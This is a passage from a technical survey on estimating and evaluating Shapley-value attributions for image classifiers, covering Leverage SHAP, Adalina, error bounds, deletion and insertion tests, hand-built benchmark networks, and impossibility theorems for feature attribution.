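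In tests on eight tabular datasets, using tree ensembles with known Shapley values, Leverage SHAP reduced the error by about half on average compared with the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP software. On the Communities dataset, with ten model calls per feature, the median squared error relative to the true values was 0.9% for Leverage SHAP, 1.6% for the optimised KernelSHAP and 8.8% for the plain version. The released program fixes the number of coalitions of each size instead of drawing it at random. Musco and Witter believe that their guarantee still holds for this version but haven't proved it.

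### Adalina

Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, remove the regression, which also saves memory. Solving KernelSHAP's regression directly requires a table with $n^2$ entries, around 20 gigabytes for 50,176 pixels. Adalina stores only a few lists of $n$ numbers. It draws a coalition size $s$ with probability $q_s$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(n-s)}$, draws a random coalition $S_t$ of that size, and runs the model on it. After $T$ calls, the estimate is

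$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{v(N) - v(\emptyset)}{n} + \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(v(S_t) - \bar v\bigr)\,z_i(S_t),$$

where $\bar v$ is the average output over the sampled coalitions. The factor $z_i(S)$ is $\frac{1}{q_s\,s}$ if player $i$ is in $S$ and $-\frac{1}{q_s(n-s)}$ if not. Everyone starts with an equal share, and a coalition with an above-average output raises the scores of its members and lowers everyone else's.

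In the bird example, sizes 1 and 2 are equally likely. Only {1, 2} and {1, 3} have an output of 1, and their factors are (1, 1, −2) and (1, −2, 1). Each of the six coalitions has probability 1/6, so the average adjustment is (1/3, −1/6, −1/6). Adding 1/3 to each entry gives the Shapley values, (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

Subtracting $\bar v$ doesn't change the estimate on average, but it reduces the variance. Subtracting the true average output, 1/3, would reduce the mean squared error for the bird from $\frac{11}{6T}$ to $\frac{7}{6T}$. Adalina has to estimate this average, which adds an error that shrinks as $1/T^2$.

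For KernelSHAP, Covert and Lee suggested evaluating each coalition together with its complement. According to the same theory, pairing helps this type of estimator if the two outputs tend to be high together, or nearly so. This is not the case in the bird example, where the complement of a coalition with an output of 1 always has an output of 0. Pairing there gives a mean squared error of $\frac{5}{3T}$, which is better than the basic version but worse than subtracting the average.

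If all outputs lie between $-C$ and $C$, Adalina reaches an $\ell_2$ error of $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$ after

$$\frac{36\,n\,D\,C^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}$$

calls, where $D$ is slightly below $\pi^2$ when there are many players. The number of players doesn't appear in the logarithm, because the proof bounds the whole list of errors at once instead of adding up failure chances player by player. The assumption about $C$ matters more than it may seem. For a probability, $C$ can be 1/2, because subtracting 1/2 from every output leaves the Shapley values unchanged. For a logit, which has no fixed limits, a user would need to find a bound that holds for all $2^n$ masked images.

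| Method | Error measured | Order of model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | $\ell_\infty$ | $(n/\varepsilon^2)\log(n/\delta)$ |
| Permutation sampling | $\ell_2$ | $(n^2/\varepsilon^2)\log(n/\delta)$ |
| Leverage SHAP | Regression error, relative to the best fit | $n\log(n/\delta) + n/(\rho\delta)$ |
| Adalina | $\ell_2$ | $(n/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$ |

With $\delta = 0.05$, the bounds require these numbers of calls for an output that is a probability:

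| Guarantee | 196 patches | 50,176 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling, every error at most 0.01 | $3.5 \times 10^7$ | $1.5 \times 10^{10}$ |
| Permutation sampling, every error at most a tenth of the average share | $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Adalina, root-mean-square error at most a tenth of the average share | $1.3 \times 10^9$ | $9.7 \times 10^{13}$ |

Adalina's bound is nearly 4,000 times lower for pixels, though it limits the typical error rather than the largest one. At a hundred trillion calls per image, it is still impractical. The constants in these bounds are also loose. Li and colleagues' theory gives a bound about 11 times lower for a simpler version that always subtracts 1/2 instead of the estimated average, even though subtracting the average usually makes the estimates more accurate.

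Their experiments used tree models with up to 3,072 features, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. Adalina performed consistently well for other ways of weighting coalitions, but for the Shapley value, a version of KernelSHAP that subtracts an amount proportional to coalition size could be significantly better. This probably helps because larger coalitions tend to have higher outputs, which subtracting a constant can't account for.

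### Why the estimators resemble each other

Several of these methods are variants of one another. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) analyses KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP and related estimators together, and proves the first guarantee for KernelSHAP that holds for a finite number of samples. An earlier type of result describes the distribution of KernelSHAP's errors as the number of samples goes to infinity. *Shapley Values* (2025) gives a result of this type and checks it on a game with four players.

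The size distribution that Adalina uses comes from OFA, an earlier algorithm by Li and Yu. Chen and colleagues later arrived at the same distribution as a compromise between those of KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP. Li and colleagues prove that, for games with bounded outputs, it gives the lowest bound within their framework. Without that assumption it can be worse than Leverage SHAP's distribution, by a factor of $\sqrt n$ in a game that Chen and colleagues constructed, where the outputs grow with the number of players.

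In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, regression was more accurate than simple averaging for the same number of coalitions, but slower. The explained model was a decision tree, so that exact values were available for comparison. A tree's output usually depends on far fewer pixels than a neural network's, so trees may be an easier case.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the advantage of regression. It shows that the main part of the error depends only on how often each coalition is drawn and which surrogate the method subtracts from the model's output. KernelSHAP's regression implicitly subtracts an additive surrogate, so only the non-additive part of the game causes errors. This description becomes accurate once the number of calls exceeds $n$ times some power of $\log n$. The paper's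 own method, EASE, uses a pilot sample to choose the surrogate and the sampling probabilities, then draws new coalitions for the final estimate. It had lower errors than existing methods for the same number of calls.

These results don't give users a reliable number of calls for their own model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds contain quantities nobody can compute efficiently. Nobody can compute $\gamma$ efficiently either, because it depends on the unknown Shapley values. A user could estimate an upper limit for $L^*$ by testing an additive fit on coalitions that weren't used to fit it, but the bounds would still contain unspecified constants.

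### Could a better algorithm need far fewer calls?

If nothing is known about the model, computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating all $2^n$ coalitions. An algorithm that skips one coalition gives the same answer for two games that differ only in that coalition's value. The two games have different Shapley values, so the answer is wrong for at least one of them. *Local Shapley* (2026) uses a standard argument of this kind for data valuation.

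Less is known about approximate values. Bachrach and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can match the accuracy of random sampling with a polynomial number of calls, and that no randomised algorithm can do much better than random sampling. *Data Banzhaf* proves that an $\ell_\infty$ error of $\varepsilon$ takes at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ calls, while its own algorithm uses about $1/\varepsilon^2$. These results are for Banzhaf values, which weight all coalitions equally, and don't automatically apply to Shapley values.

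A simple example suggests that $1/\varepsilon^2$ is also unavoidable for Shapley values. In a game with $n$ players, where $n is large, let a separate coin flip, made in advance, set each coalition's output to 0 or 1. The output is 1 with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ if the coalition includes player 1, and $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ otherwise. Player 1's Shapley value is then close to $2\varepsilon$, provided that $\varepsilon$ is much larger than $1/n$. To tell this game from one with fair coins, an algorithm has to detect a slight bias, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ flips, and observing each flip requires a model call.

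An image classifier's outputs are much more regular than a list of coin flips. Methods that need far fewer model calls have to use that regularity by making assumptions about the model or the data.

### Sampling error and structural bias

If a method changes the game, its estimates $\hat\phi_i$ converge to some other quantity $\phi'_i$ instead of the original Shapley value $\phi_i$. The total error then has two parts:

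$$|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \le \underbrace{|\hat\phi_i - \phi'_i|}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{|\phi'_i - \phi_i|}_{\text{structural bias}}.$$

The bounds above limit only the sampling error. For example, patch 3 of the bird has a Shapley value of 1/6, but its Owen value is 0 when the other two patches form a group. A program could take enough samples to estimate the Owen value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, and the resulting interval would be valid for the Owen value but would not contain 1/6.

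*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) derives an interval from Hoeffding's inequality, but warns that the interval covers the average of the paper's own estimator and gives no information about the true values.

Structural bias has a simple limit if the new game has the same players and nearly the same value function. *Shapley Valuation of Finite-Copy Quantum Data Depends on Physical Access* (2026) proves that if every coalition's value is too low by an amount between 0 and $\eta$, each Shapley value is off by at most $\eta$. If the errors can go in either direction, the limit is $2\eta$. The proof uses only linearity and the fact that the Shapley weights add up to 1, so it also applies to images. However, $\eta$ must be at least as large as the biggest error in any coalition's value, and with 196 patches, even $\eta = 0.01$ allows a bias of about four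 times the average share when errors can go in either direction.

The table compares the approaches from the earlier sections. Trained explainers and fitted surrogates usually use patches as players, so interpreting their values at the pixel level also requires the assumption for regions.

| Approach | What a guarantee can cover | Link to the original values | Can a user check the link? |
|---|---|---|---|
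| Latent features | Values of latent features, for decoded images | None in general | No |
| Regions as players | Values of the regions | No interactions among three or more pixels | Partly, by splitting regions |
| Owen values | Owen values for one grouping | No interactions among three or more pixels | Partly, by changing the grouping |
| h-Shap | Pixel values | One important pixel is enough for an output of 1 | Partly, by isolating regions |
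| L-Shapley and C-Shapley | Values in small local games | Distant pixels are almost independent | A test can refute it but not confirm it |
| GraphSHAP-IQ | Exact values of the nodes | Linear pooling and output layer | Yes, from the architecture |
| Trained explainers | Average error over many images | The new image resembles the training images | Partly, with new coalitions |
| Fitted surrogates with correction | Values of the original players | No assumption needed | Not applicable |

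Using latent features as the players makes the guarantee meaningful because there are few of them. With 16 latent features, about 2.2 million calls guarantee errors of at most 0.01, which is small compared with an average share that can be as high as 0.06. But the resulting values are for latent features, not pixels, and no formula converts a value for a feature such as stroke thickness into values for pixels.

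Computing values for regions instead of pixels also changes the question, but less, because a region's value can be compared with the sum of its pixels' values. *From Points to Coalitions* (2025) proves a Hoeffding-type guarantee for groups of training examples in a hierarchy. The guarantee covers a group's value in a game whose players are groups, and the same would hold for regions of an image. To look for bias, a user can split one region in two and recompute the values. If the two halves don't add up to the old value, interactions among three or more players are affecting the result. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a different split might have revealed a discrepancy.

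Owen values score every pixel, but under a different rule, so they also differ from the original Shapley values unless the larger interactions are zero. Among the regional methods, only h-Shap returns the original Shapley value of each pixel when its assumption holds, and the number of calls it needs grows with the logarithm of the image size. A user can test the assumption by showing the classifier one important region at a time.

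L-Shapley and C-Shapley are meant to approximate the original values, and their theorems are unusual in bounding the structural bias. The bounds are $4\varepsilon$ and $6\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ measures the dependence between distant features and is unrelated to the tolerance in a sampling guarantee. Nobody can verify that $\varepsilon$ is small enough for an image, so these methods are guaranteed to give the local values, but they approximate the original values well only under an untested assumption. GraphSHAP-IQ reduces the number of model calls needed for the original values without introducing bias, but only when receptive fields are small.

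A trained explainer keeps the original players, but its guarantee covers only the average error over many images, so no number of training calls bounds the error on a particular image.

A fitted surrogate reduces the number of calls needed to estimate the model's Shapley values if a program corrects the surrogate with new coalitions. By linearity, sampling then only has to estimate the Shapley values of the residual, the difference between the model and the surrogate. If the surrogate were within 0.05 of the model on every coalition, $C$ in Adalina's bound would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 and the number of calls would fall by a factor of 100. For 196 patches and a typical error of a tenth of the average share, that means 13 million calls instead of 1.3 billion. A user can't confirm the limit of 0.05 for all $2^{196}$ coalitions, but the standard error depends on the average squared residual, which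 the user can estimate from the sampled coalitions.

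## How attributions are tested, and what they reveal about a model

Guaranteeing accurate Shapley values for pixels takes far more model calls than anyone can run, so researchers mostly judge attribution methods by experiment. They can test whether the scores are close to the true Shapley values, whether the ranking predicts how the model behaves, and whether the explanation tells a user anything about the model. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For the bird classifier, the remove-one scores (1, 0, 0) are far from the Shapley values (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), but the two deletion curves are identical because both methods rank the head first and removing the head takes the output to 0.

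### Exact values exist only for small games

Checking the numbers requires exact Shapley values, and for an arbitrary network that means running all $2^n$ coalitions. The benchmark in *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) is typical of what is feasible:

| Explained model | Players | Number of players |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Superpixels | 14 |
| Two vision transformers | Image patches | 16 |
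| DistilBERT, a text classifier | Words or parts of words | 14 |
| TabPFN-3, a model for tables | Features | 13–20 |
| Tree ensembles | Features | 64–111 |

The games with more than 20 players all use tree ensembles, which have a fast exact algorithm.

The method, ShapleyOG, uses the results so far to choose which coalitions to run next. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the output of each untried coalition and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. It then runs the coalition that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values, together with its complement. The Shapley values depend only on the differences $v(S) - v(N \setminus S)$, so the Gaussian process needs just one data point per pair.

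Rundel and colleagues measure accuracy by the squared error of the estimates divided by the sum of the squared true values. (For the bird, the remove-one scores and equal shares for all three patches both have an error of 1/3.) Averaged over the games, ShapleyOG had the lowest error of seven estimators at every budget from 256 to 8,192 calls. It sometimes needed only half as many calls as its strongest competitor. But choosing coalitions takes time, so the method is worthwhile only if a model call takes about a tenth of a second or more. An image classifier on a graphics card is usually much faster than that, but filling gaps with a diffusion model can take several seconds per image.

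These tests provide little evidence about pixel-level attributions. In a 4 by 4 grid on a 224 by 224 image, each player contains 3,136 pixels. The largest budget covers half of all coalitions for 14 players and an eighth for 16, but for 196 patches it would cover about one in $10^{55}$. The tree games have more players, but a tree may use only a few of its features for any one prediction. Rundel and colleagues leave open whether their advantage persists in very large games. For 196 patches, the best available reference values are long-run estimates, like those used to test ViT Shapley. For an ordinary trained classifier, no exact values are available for comparison when the players are the image's 50,176 pixels.

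### Deletion curves depend on the fill

Deletion curves don't need exact values, but they again require a choice of fill for removed pixels. If the fill is black, each point on the curve is $f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$ with a black baseline $b$. Black-baseline Shapley values divide up this same value function, so the test favours attributions that use the same fill. Likewise, JBshap beat the baseline method only when the curve tracked output times density, the quantity that JBshap divides up.

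Even with a matching fill, exact Shapley values may not give the best curve. Suppose two patches are worth 0.6 together and nothing separately, and a third is worth 0.4 by itself. The Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Removing the patches from highest value to lowest gives outputs of 1, 0.6, 0 and 0. Removing one of the pair first and the third patch next gives 1, 0.4, 0 and 0. The output falls more steeply in the second case, even though that order contradicts the Shapley values.

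Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion score on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the ranking changed considerably between 11 fills, which included noise, single colours and local averages. They also prove that for a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + \beta_0$, the best method depends on how the test alters pixels. Replacing pixel $i$ with zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so the best attribution is that product, which is also the Shapley value for a zero baseline. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel, the output changes by $w_i/2$ on average. This change doesn't depend on the brightness $x_i$, so the best attribution is the gradient, $w_i$.

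Rankings by insertion score were much more stable, but for a bad reason. An insertion curve starts from an image made entirely of fill, and about 80% of the score came from images that were far from the training data by the network's internal measure. Picard and colleagues conclude that the test mostly measures how quickly a method gets the network back to familiar images. For most fills, the network confidently predicted some class even when the image contained only fill.

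Removing pixels can also change the output for reasons unrelated to their importance. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compares attribution-based removal with random removal and finds that isolated missing pixels contribute to the fall in the output. A scattered attribution map may therefore look better than a compact one. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found the opposite problem, that the shape of the removed area carries information. For example, removing exactly the pixels of a cat leaves a cat-shaped hole. Their test, ROAD, reduces this leak and makes different versions of the test agree more often. It also uses up to 99% less computation because it avoids retraining the classifier on images with missing pixels, an earlier remedy for unfamiliar inputs.

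Repeating the test with another fill has become more common. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which explains a recent type of vision network, uses the average colour for its main test on 1,000 images and then repeats the test with a blur. It also removes pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first, and scores the difference between the two curves. Using a second fill is a sensible precaution, although two fills can still share a bias.

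### A network with a known answer

Checking the tests themselves requires a network whose relevant pixels are known. Designing a dataset isn't enough, because a network trained on it may not use all the pixels that determine the label. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images where objects in the centre and at the edge both determined the label. It reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. Scoring attributions against the dataset would have penalised one that correctly ignored the centre.

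One test uses a 17-layer convolutional network with weights set by hand. Its images contain patches of several colours on a uniform background, and the network counts the pixels of each colour to find the most common one. Each pixel adds 1 to the logit of its colour, so its Shapley value for that logit is exactly 1 when removed pixels are filled with the background colour. Shapley values for individual pixels are rarely known, but this case is easy because the pixels don't interact until the network converts logits into probabilities.

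The researchers also built a second version with extra channels that respond unpredictably to any colour outside the designed set, which imitates how a trained network behaves on unfamiliar images. They ranked the attribution methods by agreement with the known answer and compared this ranking with the rankings from three common tests. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

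| Test | Predictable network | Network that reacts to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the change in output matches the sum of their attributions. It did best in both versions. Insertion was not very good in the first version and useless in the second, so unfamiliar inputs can't be its only problem.

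The attribution methods were sensitive to their settings too. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the image, passed Zhang and colleagues' accuracy threshold with the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), as the baseline. It failed with black, (0, 0, 0), which looks almost the same to a person. LIME passed or failed depending on which program segmented the image, and did best with SAM. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP values for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

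Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-built colour counter is not much like a trained classifier, and their experiments don't include transformers. There is reason to distrust a method or test that fails in these experiments, but passing is weak evidence that it works elsewhere.

### Overlap with the object

Many papers, including those on ShapBPT and O-Shap, instead compare the attribution map with the object's outline or bounding box. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls such scores localisation metrics. They measure whether the map highlights the object, but the classifier may not be using the object.

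If the output of the classifier that recognises huskies by the snow depends only on the background, the exact Shapley values for the dog's pixels are zero, and so is their overlap with the dog's outline. A segmentation program could get the highest possible score by outlining the dog perfectly, without ever running the classifier. Overlap is a fair test when there is independent evidence that the classifier uses the object, as with the coloured patches above. Otherwise, a low score could mean that the attribution is wrong or that it has revealed a fault in the classifier.

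### When an explanation rules anything out

The segmentation program's outline contains no information about the classifier, because it would be the same for any other classifier. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn this idea into a definition:

1. Start with a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that the model could be, given what the user already knows.
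2. Keep the functions that give the model's prediction at the explicand $x_0$. Call this set $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$.
3. Of these, keep the functions that would also receive the same explanation at $x_0$. Call this set $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$.
4. The explanation is informative if $R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}})$.

$R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels:

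$$R_n(\mathcal F) = \mathbb E_x\, \mathbb E_\sigma \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i f(x_i).$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are random points from the data distribution, and each label $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The functions left after an explanation rules some out must be worse at fitting random labels than the original set, so ruling out a few odd functions isn't enough.

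Suppose a model has one feature and two equally likely cells, with a constant output between −1 and 1 in each. The output in the explicand's cell is 0, and the output $c$ in the other cell is unknown. For $n = 1$, the random point lands in the other cell half the time, and some function in the class then matches its label exactly, so the complexity is 1/2. The feature's Shapley value is the prediction minus the average output, or $-c/2$. Knowing this value reveals $c$, which leaves a single function with a complexity of 0, so the explanation is informative.

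Günther and colleagues extend this to $d$ features, each divided into $k$ intervals, which gives a grid of $k^d$ cells. If every cell can contain data, marginal Shapley values are informative for all $n \ge k^d - 1$. Here $n$ is the number of random points in the complexity measure, not the number of model calls or training images.

| Features | Intervals per feature | Points in the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
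| 2 | 10 | 99 |
| 16 | 2 | 65,535 |
| 784 | 2 | About $10^{236}$ |

The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so the explanation might also be informative for a smaller $n$. The proof requires a point in every cell except the explicand's. Labels at all these points determine the whole function, including its average output. By efficiency, the sum of the Shapley values already determines that average, so some labellings are inconsistent with the explanation. This argument doesn't use the individual attributions, so a user who received only the model's average output would pass the same test.

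The assumption that every cell can contain data fails for images, and Günther and colleagues give a counterexample for data on a manifold. There are two features, the data lie on the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$, and the user already knows that the average output is zero. Marginal Shapley values are then uninformative for every $n$, because we can modify any function in $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ by replacing only its values in cells off the diagonal with those of the explained model. For an explicand $x_0$ on the diagonal, the new function has the same Shapley values as the model but behaves like the original function on real data.

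Conditional values don't help here, since both features always get half the prediction, as in the two-pixel example.

Marginal Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, whatever the number of points $n$, because a deep enough tree can fit any finite set of points with tiny leaves that don't affect the Shapley values at $x_0$. For trees of limited depth, the values become informative once $n$ is large enough.

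One could object that a local explanation should describe one prediction, not the model's behaviour elsewhere. Shapley values also count as uninformative for sums of deep trees that each use a single feature, yet there a feature's value is exactly what its own tree contributes compared with that tree's average, which seems a perfectly good explanation of the prediction. Günther and colleagues reply that one can't judge an explanation algorithm by looking at each prediction in isolation. They recommend that developers also disclose how simple or robust the model is, or show that its explanations stay stable around the input being explained. They prove that stability helps for gradients, but not for Shapley values. Their theory covers images in principle, but they haven't studied what it implies for real image classifiers.

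### Impossibility theorems and replies

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a narrower question: what happens to the output if one feature changes slightly? Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.5 and the baseline is black. Here are two models of that pixel:

- Model A outputs the brightness $x$.
- Model B outputs $1.5x$ up to a brightness of 0.4, and $1 - x$ above that.

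Models A and B both output 0.5 for the explicand and 0 for black, so the pixel's Shapley value is 0.5 in both. Making the pixel slightly brighter raises A's output and lowers B's.

The theorem extends this example to every method, including SHAP, whose attributions add up to the output minus its average over the baseline and which treats the terms of an additive model separately. Suppose a user guesses from the attribution which of two local behaviours the model has. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size, the guaranteed success rates for the two behaviours add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

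This is a worst case over all models in the class, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting the effect of changing a pixel by up to 10% of its range. Gradients and LIME did no better on images, although they sometimes did much better on tabular data. The SHAP program also blocked out groups of pixels instead of estimating each pixel's value separately. The image results may therefore reflect the difficulty of predicting the effect of a single pixel as much as the theorem.

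They propose testing the model directly. To find out whether a small change to a feature matters, a user can try random changes and see whether the output changes. For one feature of a model whose output can't change faster than its input, five calls have a 92% chance of detecting a 1% effect from changes of up to 5%. For a watermark of ten pixels that can all change independently, the number rises to about 20,000 calls, and for 100 pixels the same formula gives about $10^{40}$. But to see what happens without the watermark, a user can paint over it and run the model once more.

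Defenders of Shapley values can also point out that they were never meant to describe small changes. They average the effects of replacing features with a fill, and a nonzero exact value proves that the feature changes the output of at least one coalition. A value of zero, however, doesn't prove that the feature has no effect. If a classifier outputs 1 when exactly one of two patches is visible and 0 otherwise, both patches have a Shapley value of 0, yet removing either from the full picture changes the output to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that made this mistake, taking values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect.

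*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete all at once. Take the two matching pixels from earlier, where training could produce either the model $x_1$ or the model $x_2$. A faithful ranking puts pixel 1 first for the first model and pixel 2 first for the second, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. Declaring a tie avoids the contradiction but leaves the ranking incomplete. The proof checker Lean has verified the four-line proof.

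The paper's remedy, DASH, gains stability by using an ensemble of models. It is of little use to an auditor with one deployed classifier, because models in the ensemble may rely on different pixels than that classifier does.
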